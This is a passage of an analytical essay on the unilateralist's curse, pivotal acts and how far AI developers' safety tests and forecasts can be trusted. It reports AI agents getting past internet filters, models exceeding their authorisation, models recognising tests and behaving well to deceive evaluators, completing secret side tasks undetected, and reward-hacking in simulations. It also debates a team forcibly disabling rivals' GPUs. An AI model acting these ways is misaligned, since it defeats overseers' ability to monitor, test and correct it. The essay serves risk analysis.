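If the deployment cost *I* is 10 units and the loss from a catastrophe *D* is 100, a developer that gives both AIs a 70% chance of being aligned needs a prize of at least 14 units to go first. If it gives its own AI 70% and the rival's only 50%, the minimum prize falls to −14, so it would go first even if winning earned it nothing. This is close to the motive for a pivotal act, whose whole purpose is to prevent the rival's AI.

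The reasoning is sound if the developer really is safer and its rival really would deploy. But it can lead people who distrust the existing companies to found new ones, as Musk did with xAI. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. His new company may well be more careful than OpenAI, but each additional team capable of acting alone makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

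### Yudkowsky and Soares on developers' motives

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, offer a less flattering explanation in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that incentives play some part, since an engineer who thinks OpenAI will destroy the world with or without her may as well take the salary. Musk said in 2025 that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator, a reason quite different from the one Tan cites.

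Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on psychology, and think AI researchers have grown used to risks that no other engineers would accept. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while Amodei has discussed a 10–25% chance of catastrophe and added that things will probably go fine. They cite anaesthetists as a precedent. For more than two decades, anaesthetists tolerated a death rate over a hundred times higher than today's. They had studied safety extensively but apparently thought their record was already good.

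The two authors also blame ordinary overoptimism about new projects. They think nobody should take AI companies' estimates seriously, just as nobody should believe a contractor who has never built a bridge and says there is at most a 20% chance of running into obstacles. They also suspect that some executives who talk about extinction don't quite believe what they say.

Their last explanation is a selection effect. Some people in 2015 thought aligning a superintelligence might be really difficult, and "None of them founded OpenAI." On this account, most of the people who started companies had heard the arguments for danger and had convinced themselves that things would be fine.

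The selection story is plausible, but the evidence for it is the recollection of two people who have been on one side of the dispute from the beginning, and they present parts of their account as guesses. The story is also hard to refute, because if a founder estimates that the risk is low, they can call him overoptimistic, and if he estimates that it is high, they can say that he has grown numb or doesn't mean it. A better test is what companies do when they get bad news about their own AIs.

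### Reasons for optimism inside the companies

Researchers at AI labs have their own reasons for confidence. One participant, who had left a frontier company, told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies had watched AI improve for years while outsiders' arguments against further progress turned out to be false. That is a good reason to trust their forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but a weaker reason to trust their judgment about alignment, because correctly predicting that a model would learn to program doesn't show that anyone can control the model.

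Another participant, who was still at a frontier company, expected AI to automate research gradually, without a sudden breakthrough, and was impressed by how openly the company's leaders discussed the dangers. Altman has defended releasing models step by step so that society can get used to them. If problems appear while models are still too weak to do harm, developers can learn from them. OpenAI says its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, is safer than earlier ones. However, an analyst quoted in Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, says it may be less transparent.

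Gradual progress is probably the best of these reasons, but it supports releasing models much better than it supports a pivotal act. A company can release a slightly better chatbot, watch what happens and withdraw it. Melting the world's GPUs would be a large jump from anything the AI had done before.

Not everyone at these companies is optimistic in the same way, or at all. Jasmine Sun, whose podcast interview Qureshi introduces, has had long off-the-record conversations with frontier researchers. She found some who were hopeful for humanity, some who thought the technology was inevitable, some who feared ending up in a permanent underclass and some who wanted to build a worthy successor to humans. People in the last group might be untroubled by an outcome that others would call a failure.

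### The pauses of 2026

The leading companies also showed restraint in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

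OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got past the filters meant to keep it off the open internet and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that the company stopped that run and announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

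A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In the company's own tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

There is evidence that developers respond to bad news. OpenAI gave up a product launch because of its own test results, in a market where delay is expensive. Anthropic had also voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* treated as a sign that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability.

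But the September pause and the shelved release followed obvious failures. The selection argument is about a team whose tests look good, either because the AI is safe or because the tests missed something. OpenAI's restraint with a model that broke the rules doesn't show what it would do with one that appeared to follow them. Pausing is also easy to reverse, but a team that thinks a rival is about to destroy the world may see holding back as irreversible.

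The companies' leaders have since talked about slowing down together. Altman told staff he was open to a slower pace, and Amodei publicly called for one. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks getting companies and countries to agree could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. In November, shares in AI companies fell sharply after the Democrats won the US midterm elections, because investors feared more scrutiny of data centres. One executive quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* still expected data centres already under construction to keep progress on track through 2028.

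If a slowdown took hold, it should make a pivotal act less tempting, because a team would have more reason to think the world could come through safely without one. An agreement that looked likely to fail might make a pivotal act more tempting to whichever team trusted the others least.

### Building AI is not attempting a pivotal act

Most people who would build or release a frontier model might never consider attempting a pivotal act. After a company releases a model, its rivals can still compete, governments can regulate and customers can refuse. A pivotal act takes those choices away from the other developers, probably breaks many laws and can't be undone. The leaders of successful AI companies who spoke to Critch rejected the case for forcibly shutting down other projects, and nothing any of them did in 2026 suggests that they have changed their minds.

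Even the strongest critics of the AI race are usually objecting to something less drastic than a pivotal act. Coxon called accepting the race a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack," according to The Washington Times (2026). He was talking about building superhuman AI, which the companies in the race already say they intend to do.

The belief that one's own AI is safer than anyone else's carries over from building AI to attempting a pivotal act, and a survey could measure it quite easily. The survey could ask staff at each frontier company how likely catastrophe is if their own company builds superintelligence first, and how likely it is if each rival does. It could then ask whether they would support stopping the rivals by force. If the staff of five companies each ranked their own as the safest, at least four of the five groups would be wrong, and researchers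 could know this without knowing how dangerous AI really is.

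## Historical cases of people who acted when their peers held back

Surveys of AI developers can't show what happens when the most confident of them acts alone, so the nearest evidence comes from people who went ahead with something that others could also have done. Thomas Austin released rabbits in Australia, Joseph Rotblat pressed for work on a British atomic bomb, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, and He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos. If the selection argument fits these cases, the others held back because they thought less of the idea, the person who acted was unusually optimistic, and the result was worse than he expected.

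### Rabbits and embryos

Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859 to hunt. He reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm." They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a clearer failure than their other historical examples, and note that many people could have done the same.

The outcome fits the selection argument, but there is little sign that Austin's neighbours had considered importing wild rabbits and decided against it. Settlers had been bringing tame rabbits to Australia since 1788 without starting a plague, so many of his neighbours would probably have agreed with him, and a vote among landowners might well have gone his way. Austin may have been no more optimistic than his peers, and simply keener on hunting.

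He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, is a better match. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, using CRISPR, a cheap and widely available gene-editing tool. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Many laboratories could have attempted this with a fertility clinic's help, but they deliberately held back. The organisers of an international summit had declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to go ahead before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Some American scientists who knew of He's plans advised him against them.

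He Jiankui evidently rated the benefits higher, or the risks lower, than these scientists did. But the twins had little to gain from the edits. Their father had HIV, and clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, which He's team also did. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people against HIV, and nobody knows what effect they will have over a lifetime. A Chinese court found that He had pursued fame and profit, and sentenced him to three years in prison. If the court was right, he had a motive that his peers' doubts could not have changed.

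### Rotblat and Ellsberg

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, noticed in 1939 that splitting a uranium atom released more neutrons than it took to split it, so a chain reaction might cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first vowed to tell nobody, and others plausibly did the same. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because Germany was probably working on a bomb.

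Bostrom and colleagues probably give Rotblat too much credit when they say he triggered the British bomb project. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, separately wrote the memorandum that got the British government's attention in 1940, so Britain would very likely have started without Rotblat. Although this makes him a weak example of one man changing history, his case shows how easily a shared silence can fail when any one of several people can break it.

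Rotblat was right about the physics. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively. Germany had mostly given up on building a bomb by 1942, largely for logistical reasons, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. By his own account, Rotblat was too pessimistic about what would happen if he kept quiet. He resembles the desperate team described earlier, which knows its own chances but underestimates the world's chances. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he should have kept quiet, and in 1939 nobody in Britain could rule out a German bomb.

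Ellsberg was one of about three dozen analysts who worked on a secret government history of the Vietnam War. He copied it, failed to persuade senators to release it, and gave it to the *New York Times*, which began publishing it in 1971. Bostrom and colleagues assume that most people with the clearance to read the study thought leaking it would do more harm than good. Ellsberg hoped the leak would help end the war. American troops stayed until 1973, so he may have been too optimistic, but many people now regard the leak as a public service.

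The silence of Ellsberg's colleagues was poor evidence that leaking the Pentagon Papers was wrong. Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison until a judge dismissed the charges because of government misconduct, and anyone else who leaked the papers would have run a similar risk. A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* adds that many of those who kept quiet had taken part in the conduct that the papers exposed. Officials protecting their reputations would keep the papers secret whether or not the public would benefit from reading them.

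### The Trinity test

In 1942, the Manhattan Project's physicists asked whether an atomic explosion might kill everyone on Earth. The project exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945, in the Trinity test in New Mexico. The physicists are the best historical example of a team checking whether its own work risked catastrophe before it acted.

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing energy that would make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere burned. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* contains an interview with Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled that J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, called this "a terrible possibility" and went to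 tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the first calculation and found ignition incredibly unlikely. Teller later asked Emil Konopinski to study the problem in more detail.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a 1946 report. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would produce with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they deliberately chose a value that exaggerated the danger, and the losses were still larger.

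The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment included in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, notes that at one "dangerous temperature" the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. That temperature was tens of billions of degrees Fahrenheit, far hotter than any bomb then under consideration could make the air. Writing a year after the test, Konopinski, Teller and Marvin still recommended further work because their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

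Compton is supposed to have set a numerical limit on the risk he would accept. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for a 1959 magazine article, which Inside Science quotes. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was "slightly less." She also quoted him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

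There are good reasons to doubt the number. In the 1970s, after another scientist had repeated it, Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability because ignition was "simply impossible," and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. The figure also varies between sources. Both of Horgan's articles give it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Bethe may have become more certain in hindsight. Time reported that he told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely," a weaker claim. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by 1991 and played down the concern that remained in 1945. *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) says that before the test ignition "could not be deemed impossible." Even in 1946, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Teller had another group redo the calculation in 1951,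 before the first hydrogen bomb test, and it reached essentially the same conclusion.

Even if the physicists did calculate a risk just below three in a million, they would also have had to allow for a mistake in the calculation. If there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error, and a 1 in 100 chance of ignition given that error, this alone would add a risk of ten in a million, more than three times Compton's limit. A similar error occurred in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

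The physicists had an advantage that a team planning a pivotal act would lack. They could make worst-case assumptions about nitrogen and still show that the atmosphere would not burn. The worst-case assumption about an AI that has passed every test is that it behaved well because it detected that it was being tested, and on that assumption the tests offer no reassurance.

The team that checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere also wanted to build the bomb, and it kept working on it during the check. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer felt they had to press ahead because of the Germans while they tried to quantify the risk. Still, Teller was free to raise the alarm, and his colleagues took him seriously.

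### Compton's standard and the fear of a rival

Yudkowsky's bar for a pivotal act is a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That limit is over 160,000 times higher than the one attributed to Compton. The two men disagree mainly about what would happen if they didn't act. Compton thought that humanity would survive a Nazi victory, whereas Yudkowsky thinks that humanity will not survive if AI developers carry on. A team that uses Yudkowsky's bar therefore also needs his forecast to be correct.

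A team can also accept a high risk because it considers defeat by a rival as bad as extinction. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. A government that considers a decisive Chinese advantage as bad as a loss of control will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

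Compton's remark supports the opposite choice. If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, holding back carries a 2% risk to human survival (20% × 10%), and going ahead raises that risk fivefold, to 10%. Katzke and Futerman call Compton's position extreme and don't rely on it. They argue that both countries would prefer mutual restraint even on selfish grounds, if each could trust the other to hold back.

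### The case for mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the strongest historical objection to holding back. They concede that the world might not be better off if people had always deferred to their peers, since much of what we now call progress began with mavericks opposed by their contemporaries. In an earlier version of their paper, they acknowledged that their principle of conformity might have required Galileo to obey the Church.

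*The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* builds on this concession. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands; Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust; and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The post concludes that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far exceed the costs, and that anyone who wants to stop an act should argue from the specific harm it would do.

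Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes better than failures. Suppose that out of 100 people who acted alone, 30 did good and 70 did harm. If we remember two-thirds of those who did good and a tenth of those who did harm, we will know of 20 successes and seven failures, and conclude that people who act alone are right about three-quarters of the time.

This is plausible, but it doesn't defeat the objection. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may have been rarer but more extreme, and a few extreme successes could outweigh many small failures. Some failures are also very memorable, including ones that hurt Australian farmers.

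Nobody has properly counted how often people who act alone turn out to be right. Such a count would have to start with people who were able to act and considered it, including those who decided not to, most of whom left no record. Writers chose the cases cited in this debate already knowing how they had ended. Austin, Rotblat and Ellsberg all appear in a paper written to explain the unilateralist's curse, and Schindler and Tubman in a post written to dispute it. Such cases can show that acting alone sometimes ends well and sometimes badly, and why the others held back. Even a dozen more famous cases wouldn't show how often a lone actor is right.

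### Brakes that already exist

Bostrom and colleagues also reply that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. If fear of the Church kept most scholars quiet, the unilateralist's curse could have done some good by bringing the number of lone initiatives closer to the right level. *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* argues that these pressures persist. People still conform by reflex and stay loyal to their friends, and dissenters still face punishments that range from execution to a missed promotion.

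Both sides have a point, and the model of Bostrom and colleagues can show what is at stake. With four agents, the best bar for acting was an estimated value of 1. If fear of punishment has already raised the bar from zero to 1, agents who raise it by another 1 to allow for the curse will have corrected twice:

| Bar for acting, with four agents | A harmful act happens (true value −1) | A good act doesn't happen (true value +1) |
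|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 (one correction) | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| 2 (both corrections) | 0.5% | 50% |

Correcting twice prevents nearly all the harmful acts, but also half of the good ones. How much an agent should hold back therefore depends on the pressures it is already under. Bostrom and colleagues think these pressures have weakened in science, where people now win prizes for originality.

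A team considering a pivotal act would be under a lot of pressure not to go ahead, since the act would probably be illegal and would appall most of the industry. But the threat of prison best deters people with modest hopes for what they are doing. Someone who believes everyone will die unless they act has little reason to fear a trial. If the act succeeded, the team might also have an AI so powerful that no government could arrest them. Legal and professional pressure would therefore stop teams that had doubts but not the most convinced team.

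### Whose opinion counts

The last reply is that the peer group can include people who are unable to act. Ellsberg's colleagues might have voted against the leak, but Bostrom et al. suggest that many outsiders would have voted for it.

Treating the public as Ellsberg's peers helps justify his leak, but he would have had to guess the public's verdict, since people couldn't judge the documents without reading them. If people may choose their peer group after making up their minds, almost anyone can find one that agrees with them. He Jiankui, for example, could have polled couples with HIV who wanted children. A team would have to choose the group by a rule it would accept even if the vote went against it, such as including everyone the act would affect. For a pivotal act, that group is everyone in the world, and they seem unlikely to vote to let a private company melt the world's GPUs.

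A better defence of the mavericks is that many of their peers did not share their aims, so the unilateralist's curse, which assumes a common aim, hardly applies. Many of the people who could have helped Tubman or Schindler but didn't supported slavery or Nazism, or were afraid of being killed. Their inaction is almost no evidence about whether helping was right. The restraint of the researchers who declined to edit embryos is more informative, because they had considered the same risks as He Jiankui and also wanted children to be healthy. A team planning a pivotal act would probably have some rivals who were worried about the AI and others who were worried about their share price, and it should give much more weight to the first group.

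### Acts that nobody can undo

Most of the successful mavericks could have failed without destroying everyone else. If Semmelweis had been wrong about handwashing, his hospital would have found out within months and gone back to its old practices. A society can tolerate many experiments like this because it keeps the ones that work and drops the rest. If ten people act alone, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, about eight will succeed. That is an excellent record if the two failures do little damage, but if a single failure would kill everyone, the chance of surviving all ten attempts is 11%.

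History can't contain an example of a gamble that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. Survivors would therefore expect to find a good track record for people who acted alone, even if some past gambles were extremely dangerous.

Readers of *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* disagree about whether technology has changed the situation. One reader thinks that if the inventor of the machine gun hadn't invented it, someone else would have done so slightly later, but that an invention could now decide whether humanity has a future. Another replies that people in every age could have said the same. This reply is a fair reason to distrust people who say their own time is special, but it doesn't help a team that plans to change the whole world permanently.

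The post makes an exception for areas that call for particular caution, such as sharing weapons technology. It claims that people understand the dangers there and that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor. Rotblat is one counterexample, and Bostrom and colleagues describe another. In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out how a hydrogen bomb works and published it, although the few governments that knew had all kept it secret. The staff understood that publishing might help other countries build the bomb, but decided that weakening nuclear secrecy was worth the risk.

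Petrov's case counts against a pivotal act. He had a warning of an attack and a system built to respond to it, and he helped avert a nuclear war by not reporting the warning as genuine. Rewarding that kind of independence means giving more people the power to stop an irreversible act, whereas a pivotal act needs only one team willing to start it.

Supporters of pivotal acts can reply that holding back may also be irreversible. If a careless developer is about to destroy the world, a cautious team that waits will not get a second chance. This argument is sound if the forecast is right, but Rotblat could have made the same argument in 1939, when he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, which it never did.

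## Whether a record of calibration could justify a team's confidence

In 1939 nobody could say how far to trust Rotblat's fear of a German bomb, because he had no record of forecasting what other countries would do. A team considering a pivotal act could have a forecasting record, because AI developers constantly predict how their own systems will behave. If the team's stated probabilities had matched events for years, it could argue that it deserves more trust than the selection argument implies.

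### Scoring a forecaster

A forecaster is well calibrated if things she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. To compare forecasters, researchers often use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

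Suppose a new AI takes ten safety tests and passes eight. Four people predicted the results beforehand:

| Stated chance of passing | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every test | 0.25 |
| 95% for every test | 0.18 |
| 80% for every test | 0.16 |
| 95% for the eight it passed, 5% for the two it failed | 0.0025 |

A person who gives an AI an 80% chance of passing each test is perfectly calibrated if it passes 80% of them, even if she has no idea which ones it will fail. A company could match her calibration by learning the AI's average pass rate and repeating it, but that wouldn't help the company judge one particular act.

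The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. Someone who believes 80% expects to score 0.16 if she reports 80%, and 0.18 if she exaggerates to 95%. But it adds little penalty when a wrong forecast is more extreme. If a disaster happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, they score 0.98 and 1.00. The logarithmic score (minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened) is 4.6 for the first and 9.2 for the second. A team that claims a tiny chance of catastrophe should record its logarithmic score.

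### What a run of successes can prove

Suppose a team claims that its forecasts are right 95% of the time, and a sceptic thinks the figure is 80%. Each correct forecast is 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.1875 times as likely if the team is right as it is if the sceptic is right. After 18 correct forecasts in a row, the evidence favours the team by more than 20 to 1, since 1.1875^17 is about 18.6 and 1.1875^18 is about 22. One wrong forecast divides the odds by four, so the team would then need 26 correct forecasts in total to pass 20 to 1.

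Eighteen forecasts is a small sample. A team that is right only 80% of the time has a 1.8% chance of getting them all right by luck. If five such teams each kept records on four subjects, there would be a 30% chance that at least one of the twenty records was perfect. A team that publishes only its best record makes the same mistake as a team that trusts the best-looking of many plans.

The lower the failure rate a team wants to demonstrate, the more trials it needs. To show with 95% confidence that an AI's failure rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 trials without a failure, because an AI that failed 1% of the time would get through 299 trials about 5% of the time. If the AI fails once, the team needs 473 trials in total. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the team needs 2,995 trials without a failure.

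Some of the behaviour that worries developers is rarer still. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions during internal use, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored. A team would need nearly 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens 0.01% of the time.

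These figures assume that the trials are independent. If a team runs ten variants of each of 30 scenarios, and the variants of a scenario always have the same result, its 300 trials count as 30. Passing them all would only put the failure rate below about 10%.

### Rehearsing the first critical attempt

By this arithmetic, five trials without a catastrophe would show with 95% confidence that a team meets Yudkowsky's bar for a pivotal act, which is a chance of catastrophe below 50%. But the team can't run even one realistic trial, because an AI that melted the world's GPUs in a trial would already have performed the act.

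In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls this the problem of the "first critical try." Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but once an AI can kill everyone, they can't learn from a sufficiently bad mistake. He expects some alignment problems to appear only in more capable systems, and others to come back after developers thought they had fixed them. One such problem is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about as early as the average one, he reasons, roughly half of the others will first appear after it, when the AI may already be hiding its behavior.

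Engineers can succeed at something nobody has done before by testing its parts separately, as NASA did with the rocket, the lander and the crew's procedures before the 1969 Moon landing. If a pivotal act consisted of ten independent parts, each with a 99% chance of working, the whole would have about a 90% chance. A team could test much of its plan part by part, but it couldn't separately test how the AI behaves when it has enough power to stop obeying, and that behavior determines whether the result is a success or a catastrophe.

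Yudkowsky accepts that a developer could bring out dangerous problems early and study them in a laboratory. To rely on this, the developer would have to foresee every problem that matters, reproduce each one realistically, and find solutions that still work in the more powerful system. Anthropic has done something like this for one problem. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes deliberately training a model on 80 real training tasks that an AI could cheat at. The resulting model would take harmful actions in simulations to get a high score, which Anthropic's released models did not do to the same degree. This is useful evidence about cheating, which the company already knew about, but much weaker evidence about problems nobody has seen yet.

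A team can estimate how much confidence its record supports by asking how likely the act is to resemble its trials. Suppose the team thinks there is a 60% chance that its AI will behave during the act as it did in testing, and a 30% chance that the act will succeed if the AI doesn't. Even if the AI never failed a test, the team's confidence in success shouldn't exceed 60% + 40% × 30% = 72%. Running more tests of the same kind can't raise this limit.

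### AIs that pass because they recognise the test

A misaligned AI may do as well in testing as an aligned one. Suppose that before testing, a team gives its AI a 50% chance of being aligned, a 40% chance of being misaligned in a way that tests would reveal, and a 10% chance of being misaligned but able to recognise tests and behave well in them. After the AI has passed a very large number of tests, the team can practically rule out the second possibility. The probability that the AI is aligned is then 50 / (50 + 10), or 83%, and more tests won't raise it. If the initial chances of the two kinds of misalignment had been 30% and 20%, the limit would be 71%. As AIs get better at recognising tests, a perfect record becomes weaker evidence of alignment.

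Anthropic found elevated signs that Opus 5 could tell when it was being tested, though fewer than in some other recent models. It tried to make the tests harder to recognise by using real code and computing environments from its own work, and concluded that the model's awareness probably hadn't significantly undermined the assessment. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks such awareness could undermine alignment assessments in general quite a bit, and a lot more if a model were dangerously misaligned. That last possibility is the important one for a pivotal act. A high average pass rate is weakest as evidence about dangerously misaligned AI, which the tests are most needed to catch, because a harmless AI has little reason to behave differently in tests.

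The same difficulty affects the risk report that Mowshowitz was reviewing, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Much of the company's case rests on its claim that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they think and do. Its evidence is that they do badly when researchers test them for this. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he objects that a model good at hiding things might also hide that ability. Anthropic accepts that many of its other conclusions would fail if this claim were false.

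The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

To overcome this limit, a team would need evidence that a deceptive AI couldn't fake. Researchers hope to get such evidence by inspecting a model's internal workings, and Anthropic is using such methods to investigate its own incidents. But a team would also need a record of how often the inspection method had caught deception that researchers did not already know about.

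### Cases where peers disagree

A team can be perfectly calibrated across all its forecasts and still be badly overconfident in the cases where other teams disagree. The earlier example of five teams, each with independent evidence that is right 75% of the time, makes this easy to see. Suppose one team gets a favourable result for 1,000 different acts and gives each a 75% chance of being good. About 750 turn out to be good, so its calibration is excellent. Here are the same 1,000 acts, divided by how many of the other four teams had an unfavourable result:

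| Other teams against the act | Number of acts | Number that are good | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 238 | 237 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 328 | 316 | 96% |
| 2 | 211 | 158 | 75% |
| 3 | 141 | 35 | 25% |
| 4 | 82 | 3 | 3.6% |

The team is too cautious when the others agree with it and far too confident when they don't. These errors cancel out, so its overall record looks reliable, with its 75% forecasts proving right 75% of the time. But its choice matters only in the last row, the decisive case, where nobody else would act.

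A team should therefore keep a separate score for forecasts that its peers disputed. In this example, all four other teams disagree with only about 8% of the team's favourable forecasts, so it would need around 220 favourable forecasts to collect 18 disputed ones.

However, each disputed forecast provides a lot of evidence. Suppose a team claims that it is right half the time when all four others disagree, instead of 3.6% of the time. Each win is 14 times as likely if the claim is true, so winning two out of two disputes would favour the claim by 196 to 1. This is one of the few ways a lone optimist could regain much of its confidence, but the team would have to count every dispute, including any it lost.

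### Whether good judgment carries over

Forecasters who do well in one field don't reliably do well in others. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, but a 1981 study found that doctors greatly overestimated the chance that their patients had pneumonia. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. Developers often learn just as quickly whether a model passed a test but may never learn whether it was aligned.

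Training improves calibration, mostly on tasks that resemble the training. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. They improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others.

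Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) followed 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than well-informed people from other fields. The worst forecasters tended to be those who explained everything with one big idea, especially when they made long-range forecasts about their own specialty. This gives some reason to doubt the forecasts of a team whose founder has a single theory of how AI will go.

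Later work by Tetlock and his colleagues is more encouraging. In a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, volunteers who received less than an hour of training had Brier scores 6–11% better than those who received none, so a score of 0.20 would fall to between 0.18 and 0.19. This improvement is small compared with the error in the last row of the table above, and the tournament questions had clear answers that usually arrived within months.

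In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the tournaments' best forecasters, known as superforecasters, and a group of subject experts how likely it was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters' median was 2.3% and the experts' was 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One question can't settle much, and both groups thought the result unlikely, but the superforecasters, who were chosen for their excellent record on world politics, did worse than experts without such a record.

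A team should get some credit for good calibration in general, since people who track their forecasts at least know how sure they feel about claims that turn out to be true 80% of the time. But a record on other subjects should count for much less than a record on alignment.

### Anthropic's risk ratings

Developers publish many judgments about the danger of their own models, but most are worded in ways that nobody can score. Anthropic's ratings are the easiest to follow over time. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of misaligned AI actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible." Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating in February 2026. In April, it kept "very low" for Claude Mythos Preview but added that the risk was higher than for earlier models,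 and it did the same for Opus 5 on 24 July.

In August the rating rose to "low." Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. When the company released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it attributed the higher rating to increased uncertainty. According to Mowshowitz, the detailed argument in the August report still supports "very low," and the company chose "low" out of caution.

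Anthropic deserves some credit for publicly admitting to more doubt after bad news. But the rise came only three weeks after the Opus 5 rating, largely because the company had learned how much its own checks could miss. Those weaknesses already existed when it gave the earlier ratings.

Nobody can check whether a risk estimate of "very low" was right, because it could mean 1% or 0.01%, and a year without a catastrophe fits either. Even if one forecaster had put the yearly risk at 1% and another at 5%, a year without a catastrophe would favour the first by only 1.04 to 1. Mowshowitz makes the same point in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) about people who think the risk is falling because no disaster has happened so far. He thinks the risk keeps rising with the models' abilities, and that the lack of a disaster is only modest evidence against this.

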